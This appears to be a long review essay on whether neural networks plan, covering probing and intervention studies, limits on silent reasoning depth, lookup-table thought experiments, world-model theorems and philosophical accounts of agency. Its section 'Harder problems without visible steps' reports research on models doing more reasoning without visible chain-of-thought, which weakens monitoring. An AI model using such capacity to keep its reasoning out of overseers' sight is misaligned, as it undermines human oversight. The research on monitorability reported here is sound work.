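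Thinking emerges only if the agent can already behave better in one thought state than in another. Hanna and Corrado report that open-source language models meet this condition. A plausible reason is that these models have learned many ways to continue a problem from human text, and the continuations that work through the problem more often reach the right answer.

The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that the environment does not change while the agent thinks, which is more realistic for answering a written question than for driving a car. It also assumes that the policy can assign any action to any state. A real network may be unable to compute some answers in one pass, in which case written reasoning would remain useful no matter how long the network was trained.

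Thinking in this model only has to move the agent into a state from which it behaves better, and it can do that without predicting an outcome. The fact that reward favoured a language model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of means-end reasoning. Testing for means-end reasoning also requires checking what the written reasoning contains and whether the answer depends on it.

### Crossing a grid before and after reasoning

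The experiment in which a language model picked up useless keys was part of a larger navigation study. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a complete map of a grid as text. The model reasoned in writing and then gave one move at a time. The researchers tested five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid.

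The model's moves were less accurate on harder grids. The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Every move was correct on open grids, compared with 66.6% in mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the start and the goal. The model could therefore head for a different square in the same maze about equally well, which a fixed policy of always going to one corner could not do.

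To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations just before it started reasoning. A probe with one hidden layer identified the contents of about 70% of squares, while a simpler linear probe never got above about 40%. On average, the probe placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but on the largest grids it identified the exact square at most 40% of the time.

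This map might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. But in an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so if the decoded map slightly misplaces the goal, a wrong move can still be right on that map by chance. The share was lowest, at 37.4%, in mazes without loops, where only one move is right. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did.

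Probes recovered the map with 75% accuracy before the model's written reasoning and 60% afterwards, while the model's next move became easier to predict. A small network that predicted ten moves at once got the first one right in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better before reasoning, though it got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time.

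Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the route. But random guessing is easy to beat, because real routes keep heading in roughly the same direction. A network that represented only the goal's location could beat it without planning a sequence of moves.

The interventions don't settle whether GPT-OSS-20B uses an internal plan. Researchers replaced its activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's move only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid, so the evidence for an internal plan is much weaker than it is for the Sokoban network, whose route researchers could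 change by editing its plan.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A model that writes verse without reasoning first provides better evidence of a plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was a variant of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it".

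Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The line normally ended "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended "a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, so the early activity had influenced how the model built the line.

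The model selected its candidate rhymes in the pass at the line break, and later passes could use them because a transformer keeps its activations for earlier tokens. But the model can't use these stored activations to continue a calculation indefinitely. A result from the twentieth layer of one pass can enter a later pass only after that pass's own twentieth layer, whereas a written word enters the next pass at the first layer.

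This follows the order Aristotle described, in which the end is fixed first and the steps are then chosen to reach it. The experiment doesn't show how the model found those steps. It might have worked backwards from "rabbit", or the active feature might have made fitting words more likely at each point.

Nainani and colleagues turned this finding into a general test. They count a model as planning for a later token if an early feature promotes that token and suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way, and prevents the later token from appearing. If the feature matters only immediately before its token, they count the model as improvising.

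Google's Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than frontier models, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymed, but the test found no planning. Some features responded to sounds and others to the idea of compulsion, and they combined to produce "habit" only at the last word. A good rhyme, like a practised run through a maze, can be produced with or without planning.

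The same model sometimes planned when it wrote short computer programs. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which is numbered 1 because the language counts from 0. A feature promoting this "1" was active when the model wrote the comma before the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. In other tasks the model improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

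One of their examples is less convincing. The model was asked to find the n-th tetrahedral number and wrote a formula containing n + 2. The researchers traced its plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find". That word presumably came before the description of the number, and a transformer can't use later text when it computes a feature. A feature there could help the model write formulas in general, but it is hard to see how it could be a plan for this one.

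The test can also miss plans because it detects only features tied to one particular token. It would overlook a plan to end on any word that rhymes, or to make a certain point in whatever words fit. Nainani and colleagues also excluded cases where the later token was already in the prompt or where suppressing a feature produced nonsense. Their results therefore show that Gemma plans in some places and can succeed without planning in others, but not how often language models plan.

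### How many steps a model can learn to take silently

Planning a rhyme requires making only one choice in advance. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests how long a chain of steps a model can work through in one forward pass, using a puzzle that can't be solved by looking at the next step alone. Several branches of equal length lead away from a starting node. The model is given all the links and the end node of one branch, and must name the first node on that branch.

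Suppose the start is 5, the target is 9, and the branches are 5–2–8–4 and 5–7–1–9. From the start, 2 and 7 look equally promising. The solver has to trace the links back from 9 to 1 to 7, and the answer is 7. Xu and colleagues call the number of nodes after the start the depth, which is 3 here. They trained each model on a single depth and gave feedback only on the final answer.

| Model | How it learned the puzzle | Greatest depth |
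|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

This measure is generous, because a model only had to do reliably better than chance with at least one number of branches. Larger models did much better with many branches but only slightly better with long ones. Adding one step to the depth could reduce a model's accuracy from perfect to chance.

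The small transformer seems to have solved the puzzle backwards, from the target to the start. When it succeeded with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the links between the two, in a clear backward order across its layers.

Models trained on depth 5 could also solve some puzzles of up to depth 8, although models trained on depths 6, 7 and 8 never learned anything useful. The models could therefore carry out more steps than they could discover from scratch. On puzzles that were too deep for them, they often named a later node on the correct branch, as if they had started tracing back from the target and stopped too soon. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors.

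The method is hard to discover partly because feedback is sparse. A model that traces four of five links correctly gets no credit for them. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass. The ceiling of 3 to 7 steps therefore applies to what models discover under sparse feedback, and they can go further if training builds the method up gradually.

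The difficulty disappeared when models wrote out the steps. After only 20 training updates on examples that traced the path backwards, they solved puzzles of depth 20, the deepest Xu and colleagues tried.

Performance also depends on what a model is trained to predict. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained small transformers on a similar puzzle with two branches. Models trained to predict only the next token chose the right branch half the time, which is chance. Models trained to predict the next two tokens reached 100% with half a million examples, even though they still produced one token at a time when tested.

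Part of the explanation is that ordinary training offers a shortcut. It gives the model the correct path so far, so the model can predict every node after the first by following a single link. But the extra prediction also helped on branching trees, where this shortcut doesn't work. Huang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, having to predict the end of the path trains the first layer to find the target. The second layer can then look up the node before the target. Their puzzle had a depth of 4 by Xu's count, just beyond what Xu's small transformer could learn.

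### What the layers could do in principle

Experiments on trained models can't establish how much look-ahead an architecture allows. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) address this question in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* by constructing transformers that carry out depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last junction and tries another path.

Two layers are enough for this if the transformer writes down each node it visits. With more layers, it can also check how promising each way forward is before writing the next node. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with $k$ layers, for any $k$ of 3 or more, can look ahead

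$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. That is 2 steps for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six.

The number grows so quickly because each additional layer doubles the distance. Suppose the activations for every node already record which nodes lie within four steps. The next layer can combine each node's record with the records of the nodes it lists, which extends the range to eight. The transformer therefore joins short stretches into longer ones for all nodes in parallel, rather than tracing each path one link at a time.

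By this formula, eight layers would allow 33 steps, whereas Xu's eight-layer transformer discovered a method for only three. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights themselves and their transformers have to be wider for graphs with more nodes. Their proof that training can produce such a search covers only the two-layer version, which learns from carefully selected examples of complete searches. The formula also limits only how far a transformer can check before each written step, not how many steps the whole search can take.

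Even so, the construction makes it unlikely that a lack of layers explains the failures at depth 4 or 6, since the large models that Xu and colleagues tested have dozens of layers. The construction also makes the number of layers a poor guide to how a network plans, because the same layers could perform a long search or no search.

### Harder problems without visible steps

Recent models can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests by 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about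 six minutes.

These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how many steps the model took. A problem can take a student 40 minutes because the key idea is hard to find, even if the solution is short, and a model that recognises the idea may need only a few steps. We therefore can't convert the result into a number of look-ahead steps. But it weakens Xu and colleagues' inference from GPT-5.4 that the limits they found were unlikely to disappear suddenly in the most capable models.

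OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies two causes of improvement in answering without written reasoning. Models have become better at predicting text in their initial training, before anyone trains them to follow instructions or reason, and their architectures have changed. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models which predict text better also solve more without written reasoning. The post adds that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which reuses its layers. If so, Astra may do many more steps in a row before each token than an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers.

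Developers can also train a model to run extra passes before it outputs a word. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) feed the network's internal state back in as input several times and train the resulting states to predict the next several tokens. They illustrate the idea with a small Sudoku, where the first empty square could hold a 1 or a 3. A later square can only hold a 3, so the first must be a 1. A model that fills in the squares in order has to take the later square into account before it fills in the first.

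The new method raised accuracy from 78% to 93.5% on 4-by-4 Sudokus and from 12.5% to 35.5% on 9-by-9 ones. Noci and colleagues also gave an ordinary model extra blank tokens before its answer. This reached 86% on the 4-by-4 puzzles and made no difference on the 9-by-9 ones, so extra computation didn't account for the whole gain. In mazes, the new method did only slightly better than ordinary training, at 21.5% compared with 18.5%.

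## A lookup table that plays perfectly and a theorem about general agents

Researchers have to infer how a trained network reached its answer, but a thought experiment can specify how each agent works. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah imagines two players of noughts and crosses. One uses the minimax procedure to work out its best move from the rules. The other looks up the current position in a table, which lists the move the first player would choose, and plays that move. The two players therefore play identically, but only the first seems to be trying to win.

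### Minimax on a nearly finished board

Minimax works backwards from the end of the game. It scores each finished board as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then assumes that the player always picks the move with the highest score and the opponent always picks the move with the lowest, and passes the scores back to the current position. Suppose it is crosses' turn on this board:

| X | X | |
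|---|---|---|
| O | O | |
| X | O | |

Taking the top right square completes a row and wins, so it scores 1. Taking the middle right square blocks noughts' row. Noughts can then take the top right, which leads to a draw, or the bottom right, which lets crosses win. Minimax scores the move by noughts' best reply, which is the draw, so it scores 0. Taking the bottom right square scores −1, because noughts then complete the middle row.

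Shah separates the two players by reversing the rules, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The scores on this board change as follows:

| Crosses takes | Ordinary rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1 | −1 |
| Middle right | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom right | −1 | 0 |

The minimax player now takes the bottom right, which was the worst move before. Noughts can't take the middle right without completing a row and losing, so the game ends in a draw. The player with the table takes the top right as usual and loses immediately.

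*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares Shah's players to the rats that choose with and without a world model, but notes that habits eventually adapt to new conditions, while a hard-coded table never does. The table is therefore more like the frozen policy that keeps pressing the lever than like a model-free learner.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block gives a similar example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block's machine stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine answers as an intelligent person would, but Block thinks it has no intelligence. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a table of this kind in 1956.

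Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could differ in intelligence even if they would respond identically to any inputs.

Shah's players don't match this closely, because they respond differently when the rules are reversed. But the maker of the table could add a second table for the reversed rules, and a third for a game in which the four corners also win. For any finite list of rules, a set of tables can match minimax on all of them. A goal-conditioned policy that has practised with worthless food is similarly prepared for a devaluation test. A behavioural test can therefore expose a table if its maker did not prepare for that test, but not if the table already covers every case.

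*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. But no conversation would expose the machine Block describes, so the reply also needs an argument that such a machine is impossible. Another response is to accept the table as an agent with an aim. *Three levels of motivation* holds that a hard-coded player is still best described as optimising its play, because that description predicts its moves.

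### The size of the table

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has replied that lookup tables like these are too extreme to guide our intuitions, but that depends on the game. A table for noughts and crosses needs at most 5,478 entries, one for each position that can occur in play. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) gives a table of 22 entries that never loses.

Chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, according to Tromp's *John's Chess Playground*. The estimate comes from a random sample of two million positions, as Tromp explains in a TalkChess forum post. A computer that filled in a trillion entries per second would need about 10²⁵ years to complete the table.

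Ngo's reply is therefore reasonable for a chess table or for Block's machine, which nobody could build and which might seem very different to us if we saw one. The reply is much weaker against Shah's example, because a table of 5,478 moves would fit in a small file and still doesn't seem to be trying to win.

Strong play in a large world is good evidence against a plain lookup table. The largest chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 270 million parameters, or one for roughly every 2 × 10³⁶ legal positions. It can't store a separate move for each position, so it must use regularities that many positions share. Those regularities could support either recognition or look-ahead.

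### Where the table came from

In the comments on Shah's post, one reader suggested that making the lookup table, or even specifying it, involved goal-directed behaviour. Someone replying agreed that some goal picks out these moves from all the possible ones, but added that the goal need not be inside the player.

Suppose three people produce identical tables. The first runs minimax on every position and writes down the results. The second plays many games and keeps the moves that tend to win. The third fills in moves at random and, by coincidence, gets all of them right. No one could tell the tables apart by playing against them.

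The broad definition of goal-directed behaviour covers the first two tables, whose moves are there because those moves tend to win, but not the third. Only the first table involved means-end reasoning, which a program carried out before any game began. AlphaZero's training similarly stores some of the results of search in its network's parameters. Planning can therefore explain a move even if the player does no planning when making it.

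This history doesn't help the player when the rules change. None of the three tables records why a move is good, so the player can't use them to work out a better move for a different goal.

### What the theorem assumes

A lookup table that serves one goal doesn't need to contain a model of how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent's policy must contain an approximate world model if the agent performs well enough on a wide range of goals. Someone could recover this model just by observing what the agent chooses when given different goals.

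The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A single game of noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because players can't remove their marks. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that its policy is deterministic, which means it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

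The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, and the number of subgoals in a sequence is its depth. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine in several steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

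The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance:

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P_{\text{best}}(\text{success})$$

The number $\delta$ limits the agent's regret, which here means the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible agent's. If the best robot would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned or how it computes its choices.

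### Recovering a probability from choices

Suppose a robot can push a door that closes by itself afterwards. Each push opens the door with probability 0.7. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Step left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times.
- Step right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

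The first step commits the robot to one alternative, so it reveals which one the robot is pursuing. The chances of success follow the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in ten independent attempts:

| $k$ | Chance of success after stepping left | Chance of success after stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
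| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent steps right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The experimenter divides the switching point by the number of pushes and gets 7/10 = 0.7. The exact match is partly luck, since the agent would switch at the same point for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

A less reliable agent can switch at a slightly different point. With $\delta = 0.4$, the robot may still step right when $k$ is 7, because 38% is more than 0.6 times 62%. It might then not switch until $k$ is 8, and the experimenter would estimate 0.8. The experimenter can recover the whole transition part of a world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

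### How the error depends on depth

If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten pushes correspond to a goal of depth 21, because each push adds two subgoals (making the push and getting the specified result) and the first step adds one more. For the door, the formula gives these maximum errors:

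| Pushes | Depth | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

A hundredfold increase in depth reduces the maximum error to about a tenth. The last column is surprising. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet if it maintains that rate for goals of depth 2,001, its choices still reveal the door's probability to within 0.05.

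The theorem is much weaker for rare events. Suppose an action has a one in a thousand chance of breaking the door. At depth 201 and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.003, three times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the assumptions while knowing very little about how likely the action is to break the door.

### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The result doesn't hold for agents that only pursue goals they must achieve at the next step. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic, and prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices don't narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability.

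Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the goal. If one action works 90% of the time and another 80%, it should choose the first, just as it should if they work 20% and 10% of the time. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with any probability. The door experiment avoids this problem by asking the agent to compare different numbers of successes from the same action, a comparison that depends on how likely each success is.

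### How realistic the assumptions are

In experiments on a single randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a world model from agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. Every agent they tested failed completely at some goals but had low average regret. As training increased from 500 to 10,000 steps of experience, the average error of the probabilities recovered from goals of depth 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034.

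These agents chose their actions using an explicit world model. The recovery procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure can extract a world model from an agent that has one. The experiment provides no evidence about what a network learns from model-free training.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming the same level of competence across all goals. An agent that completes tasks on websites may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in, and not need to understand much else. They prove that for any imperfect agent of a certain kind, and any $\delta$ below 1, the agent will fall below the required success rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

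This is consistent with the original theorem, which assumes competence only up to a chosen depth. But recovering an arbitrarily accurate model from an imperfect agent by setting ever deeper goals now seems less plausible. The proof, however, covers only agents without memory, which decide from the current state and goal. They can't keep track of which subgoals they have already met, so it isn't surprising that they fail on long sequences.

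Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. Where an agent does well on these goals and $\delta$ is below 0.5, they limit the error to

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For the door, with $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this limit is about 0.08. Larger values of $n$ shrink only the first part, so the limit never falls below about 0.03 for this $\delta$. The procedure also needs a reference value for the transition probability to check the agent against, so it is more useful for auditing what an agent knows about a familiar environment than for learning about an unfamiliar one. A model recovered from the agent's behaviour can be wrong about any transition that has not passed the check.

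Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below 0.5, and to agents that can't see the full state. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for deterministic agents. For example, the experimenter could ask the robot to choose between three openings in a row and one failure. If the probability of an opening is 0.7, three openings have a 34% chance and one failure has a 30% chance, so a perfect agent chooses the openings. Four openings have only a 24% chance, so if the experimenter asks for four instead of three, the agent chooses the failure. From these two choices, the experimenter can infer that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

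The extension to agents with limited information assumes that goals still refer to the true states, so an agent could achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, even a perfect agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

### Containing a model and consulting it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This means that if an agent performs well on enough goals of this kind, its policy must contain information about what its actions lead to. Model-free training could still produce such an agent, because the trained network could contain a model.

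Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent consults this information as a model when it acts. A lookup table can meet every assumption, because the theorem doesn't restrict how the policy works. For the door, the table could list "step right" for every $k$ from 0 to 6 and "step left" from 7 to 10. An experimenter could recover the probability from these eleven entries, but a robot that used them would just read one entry and take one step, without ever predicting what a push will do.

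A table that covered every goal would be impossibly large. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. But the proof uses only about one goal for each value of $k$ to reveal the model, so size doesn't rule out a table for those goals.

The goals in the proof also require very little planning. The robot has no time limit, so after the first step it can wander at random, as long as it pushes the door whenever it gets there. Cifuentes points out that the agent only has to reason at the beginning, when it judges which alternative is more likely to succeed. An agent's choices could therefore reveal an accurate world model even if the agent couldn't find an efficient route to the door.

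Showing that an agent uses its model requires evidence from inside the agent. The Sokoban network's weights contain part of the game's transition model, and Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence that the network uses it when their edits made the network plan a route through a wall.

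## What different accounts require of a goal-directed agent

Whether a robot that reads its first step from a table can be a goal-directed agent depends on what goal-directed agency requires. Theorists have proposed criteria based on what an agent foresees, what it wants and believes, how it learned, how well a goal predicts its behaviour, and what it represents internally.

### Foreseeing outcomes

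In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) holds that the essence of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of outcomes, which represent what would happen if the agent acted in one way or another. This ability explains how an agent can respond sensibly to a change it has never practised for. The rat with a world model, for example, changed its route as soon as it found that the best box had lost most of its value.

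*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) takes a similar view and contrasts deliberating agents with two simpler kinds. A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to what it currently perceives, and a model-based reflex agent adds a simple internal model. The paper argues that several philosophical accounts agree that an agent represents possible actions, assesses their consequences and chooses accordingly. However, the accounts it cites mainly concern free will and moral responsibility, and an animal or a machine might pursue a goal without being responsible for anything.

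The main objection is that requiring foresight is too demanding. The fire officer who ordered a crew out of a burning house did not know what was about to happen, but was clearly acting to protect them. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers have usually taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that beings that cannot act intentionally seem capable of genuine agency.

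One reply is that an agent only needs the ability to foresee outcomes and doesn't have to use it every time. In a more familiar fire, the officer could have foreseen the effects of staying or leaving. This reply doesn't apply to a frozen policy that can only choose without foreseeing outcomes.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, avoids the problem by distinguishing several forms of agency. Artificial systems that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that also use a model of the environment to search forward can do what we can reasonably call acting for reasons. AlphaZero qualifies when it runs its search program, but its policy network alone qualifies only if a forward pass contains something close enough to a search. Leela's short look-ahead and the Sokoban network's competing routes are borderline cases, because both networks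 represent future moves but neither has been shown to compare complete plans.

### Acting for a reason without deliberating

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that people act for a reason when a desire and a related belief cause what they do. For example, someone opens a window because they want fresh air and believe that opening it will let some in. Davidson denied that people deliberate before every intentional action.

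In 2012, the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued that acting for reasons can't always depend on deliberation. People also deliberate for reasons, for example because a decision is important. If every action done for a reason required deliberation, a person would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do *that*, and so on forever. So some processes must let people think and act for reasons without deliberating.

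The planning network of Jensen and colleagues, for example, used a single forward pass to choose whether to imagine a path. If it had needed to imagine a path before making this choice, it could never have started imagining.

The regress argument convincingly shows that some actions done for reasons don't come from deliberation, but it doesn't show that a given quick response is one of them. Davidson's account still requires a belief about what the action will achieve. The belief and desire also have to cause the action in the right way, which is difficult to define. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose.

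Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, apply this tradition to trained policies. They compare model-free agents to fast, intuitive human thinking and argue that such agents can have intentions without planning. They start from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if three conditions hold:

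- They want the outcome.
- They believe the action might bring it about.
- They act because of that belief.

Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching a coin, and the agent is more likely to reach it by jumping over a gap than by stopping. Ashton and Franklin suggest that the reward gives the agent something like a desire for the coin. Training makes jumping more probable because jumping tends to lead to the coin, so the resulting policy might count as a belief that jumping helps, and the agent acts on it.

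They acknowledge that this may use "belief" too loosely, since an agent without a world model can't predict what its action will change. They therefore consider another test from Duff, based on what the agent would regard as the action failing. Many model-free agents learn to estimate future reward, so a researcher could look for something like disappointment when the reward doesn't arrive.

It is hard to identify the intended outcome with this test. The CoinRun agent's estimate was high just before the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. If the agent then received no reward, the estimate would be wrong, but the error wouldn't show whether the agent had been aiming for the coin or the wall. Many agents also don't use the estimate after training, because the policy can choose actions without it.

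Human habits are also an imperfect precedent. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. Commuters who follow a familiar route without thinking did decide at some point to go to work that way, whereas a network trained from random parameters may never have formed an intention. Ashton and Franklin conclude more cautiously that we may be able to call model-free agents intentional only when we consider them together with the environment that trained them.

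### Intentions that last

Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are different from both beliefs and desires. Someone can want to go to Leeds and decide against it without being inconsistent. But once they intend to be there by noon, they treat going as settled and work out which train to catch. Unless they find a reason to reconsider, they don't have to reopen the question at every step, and they can make other plans that depend on being in Leeds.

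*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges this order of events. In model-based reinforcement learning, planning means using a model to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. This simulation is the deliberation, so an intention can't end deliberation before planning begins. The agent also chooses its end and means together. The rat that compares four paths through the maze, for example, settles on a box and a way to reach it at the same time.

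The abstract cites people's choices in multi-stage tasks as evidence that they plan this way, but agents with fixed rules can produce the same pattern of choices. Even if people simulate outcomes when they make a choice, they may still need intentions afterwards. Bratman's theory is largely about how people with limited time carry out a decision over hours or years, and a model of a single choice leaves this out.

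The chess transformer trained on Stockfish's scores can switch between winning plans without completing either, which shows what can go wrong when an agent doesn't commit to a plan. The Sokoban network carries its plan from one move to the next, so the plan has some of the persistence of an intention, although nobody has shown that it resists reconsideration as a human intention does.

An agent can also lack unity at a single moment. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that engineers will have to give AI agents capacities directed at consistency and unity of purpose, a requirement that most accounts of AI agency have overlooked. Leela sometimes finds a winning sacrifice in its middle layers but plays a quiet move because later layers favour safer moves. If agency requires unity of purpose, looking ahead correctly isn't enough, because the result must also control what the agent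 does.

### A history of learning from consequences

Other philosophers look at why an agent responds as it does. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can put thought in control. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, summarises Dretske's conditions for an output to be an action:

1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its environment.
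2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in front of the bird. The bird eats some, finds them palatable and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets and causes the pecking because of what it represents. A thermostat also has a state that tracks temperature and turns on the heating, but a designer made that connection, so on his account the thermostat isn't an agent.

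Butlin objects that an image classifier would also meet these conditions. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives the correct label for each picture and adjusts its parameters accordingly. It develops patterns of activity that correlate with pandas, and learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

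According to Butlin, the missing element is sensitivity to instrumental value. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes what the agent faces next, and the agent learns to use this to collect more reward over a whole episode. For example, the rat's first turn in the maze brings no reward by itself and matters only because of where it leads. For Butlin, an agent is a system that produces some of its outputs because of a learning process sensitive to such connections between actions and later rewards.

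This account doesn't require the agent to represent where its actions lead. Butlin includes Monte Carlo control, a simple method in which the agent plays many episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and favours the actions with the highest average total.

The account also has clear implications for agents that act in one pass:

| System | An agent, on Butlin's view? | Reason |
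|---|---|---|
| A reinforcement-learned policy with frozen parameters | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| A network trained to copy that policy's actions | No | Its training compared each output with a correct answer |
| A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer | No | It hasn't learned |
| A language model trained only to predict text | No | Its outputs didn't affect its later inputs during training |

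A chatbot would be capable of instrumental action if it could predict a user's replies, evaluate where the conversation might go and choose its words accordingly. Looking ahead at possible later words would not make a text predictor an agent if it did this only to predict the next word better.

One objection to Butlin's account is that it allows two currently identical systems to differ in agency. Suppose a network trained by imitation happened to end up with the same parameters as one trained by reward. The two would always behave the same way, yet Butlin would call only one of them an agent. Philosophers discuss a similar case, swampman, a perfect replica of a living person that appears by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that swampman would not be an agent at first.

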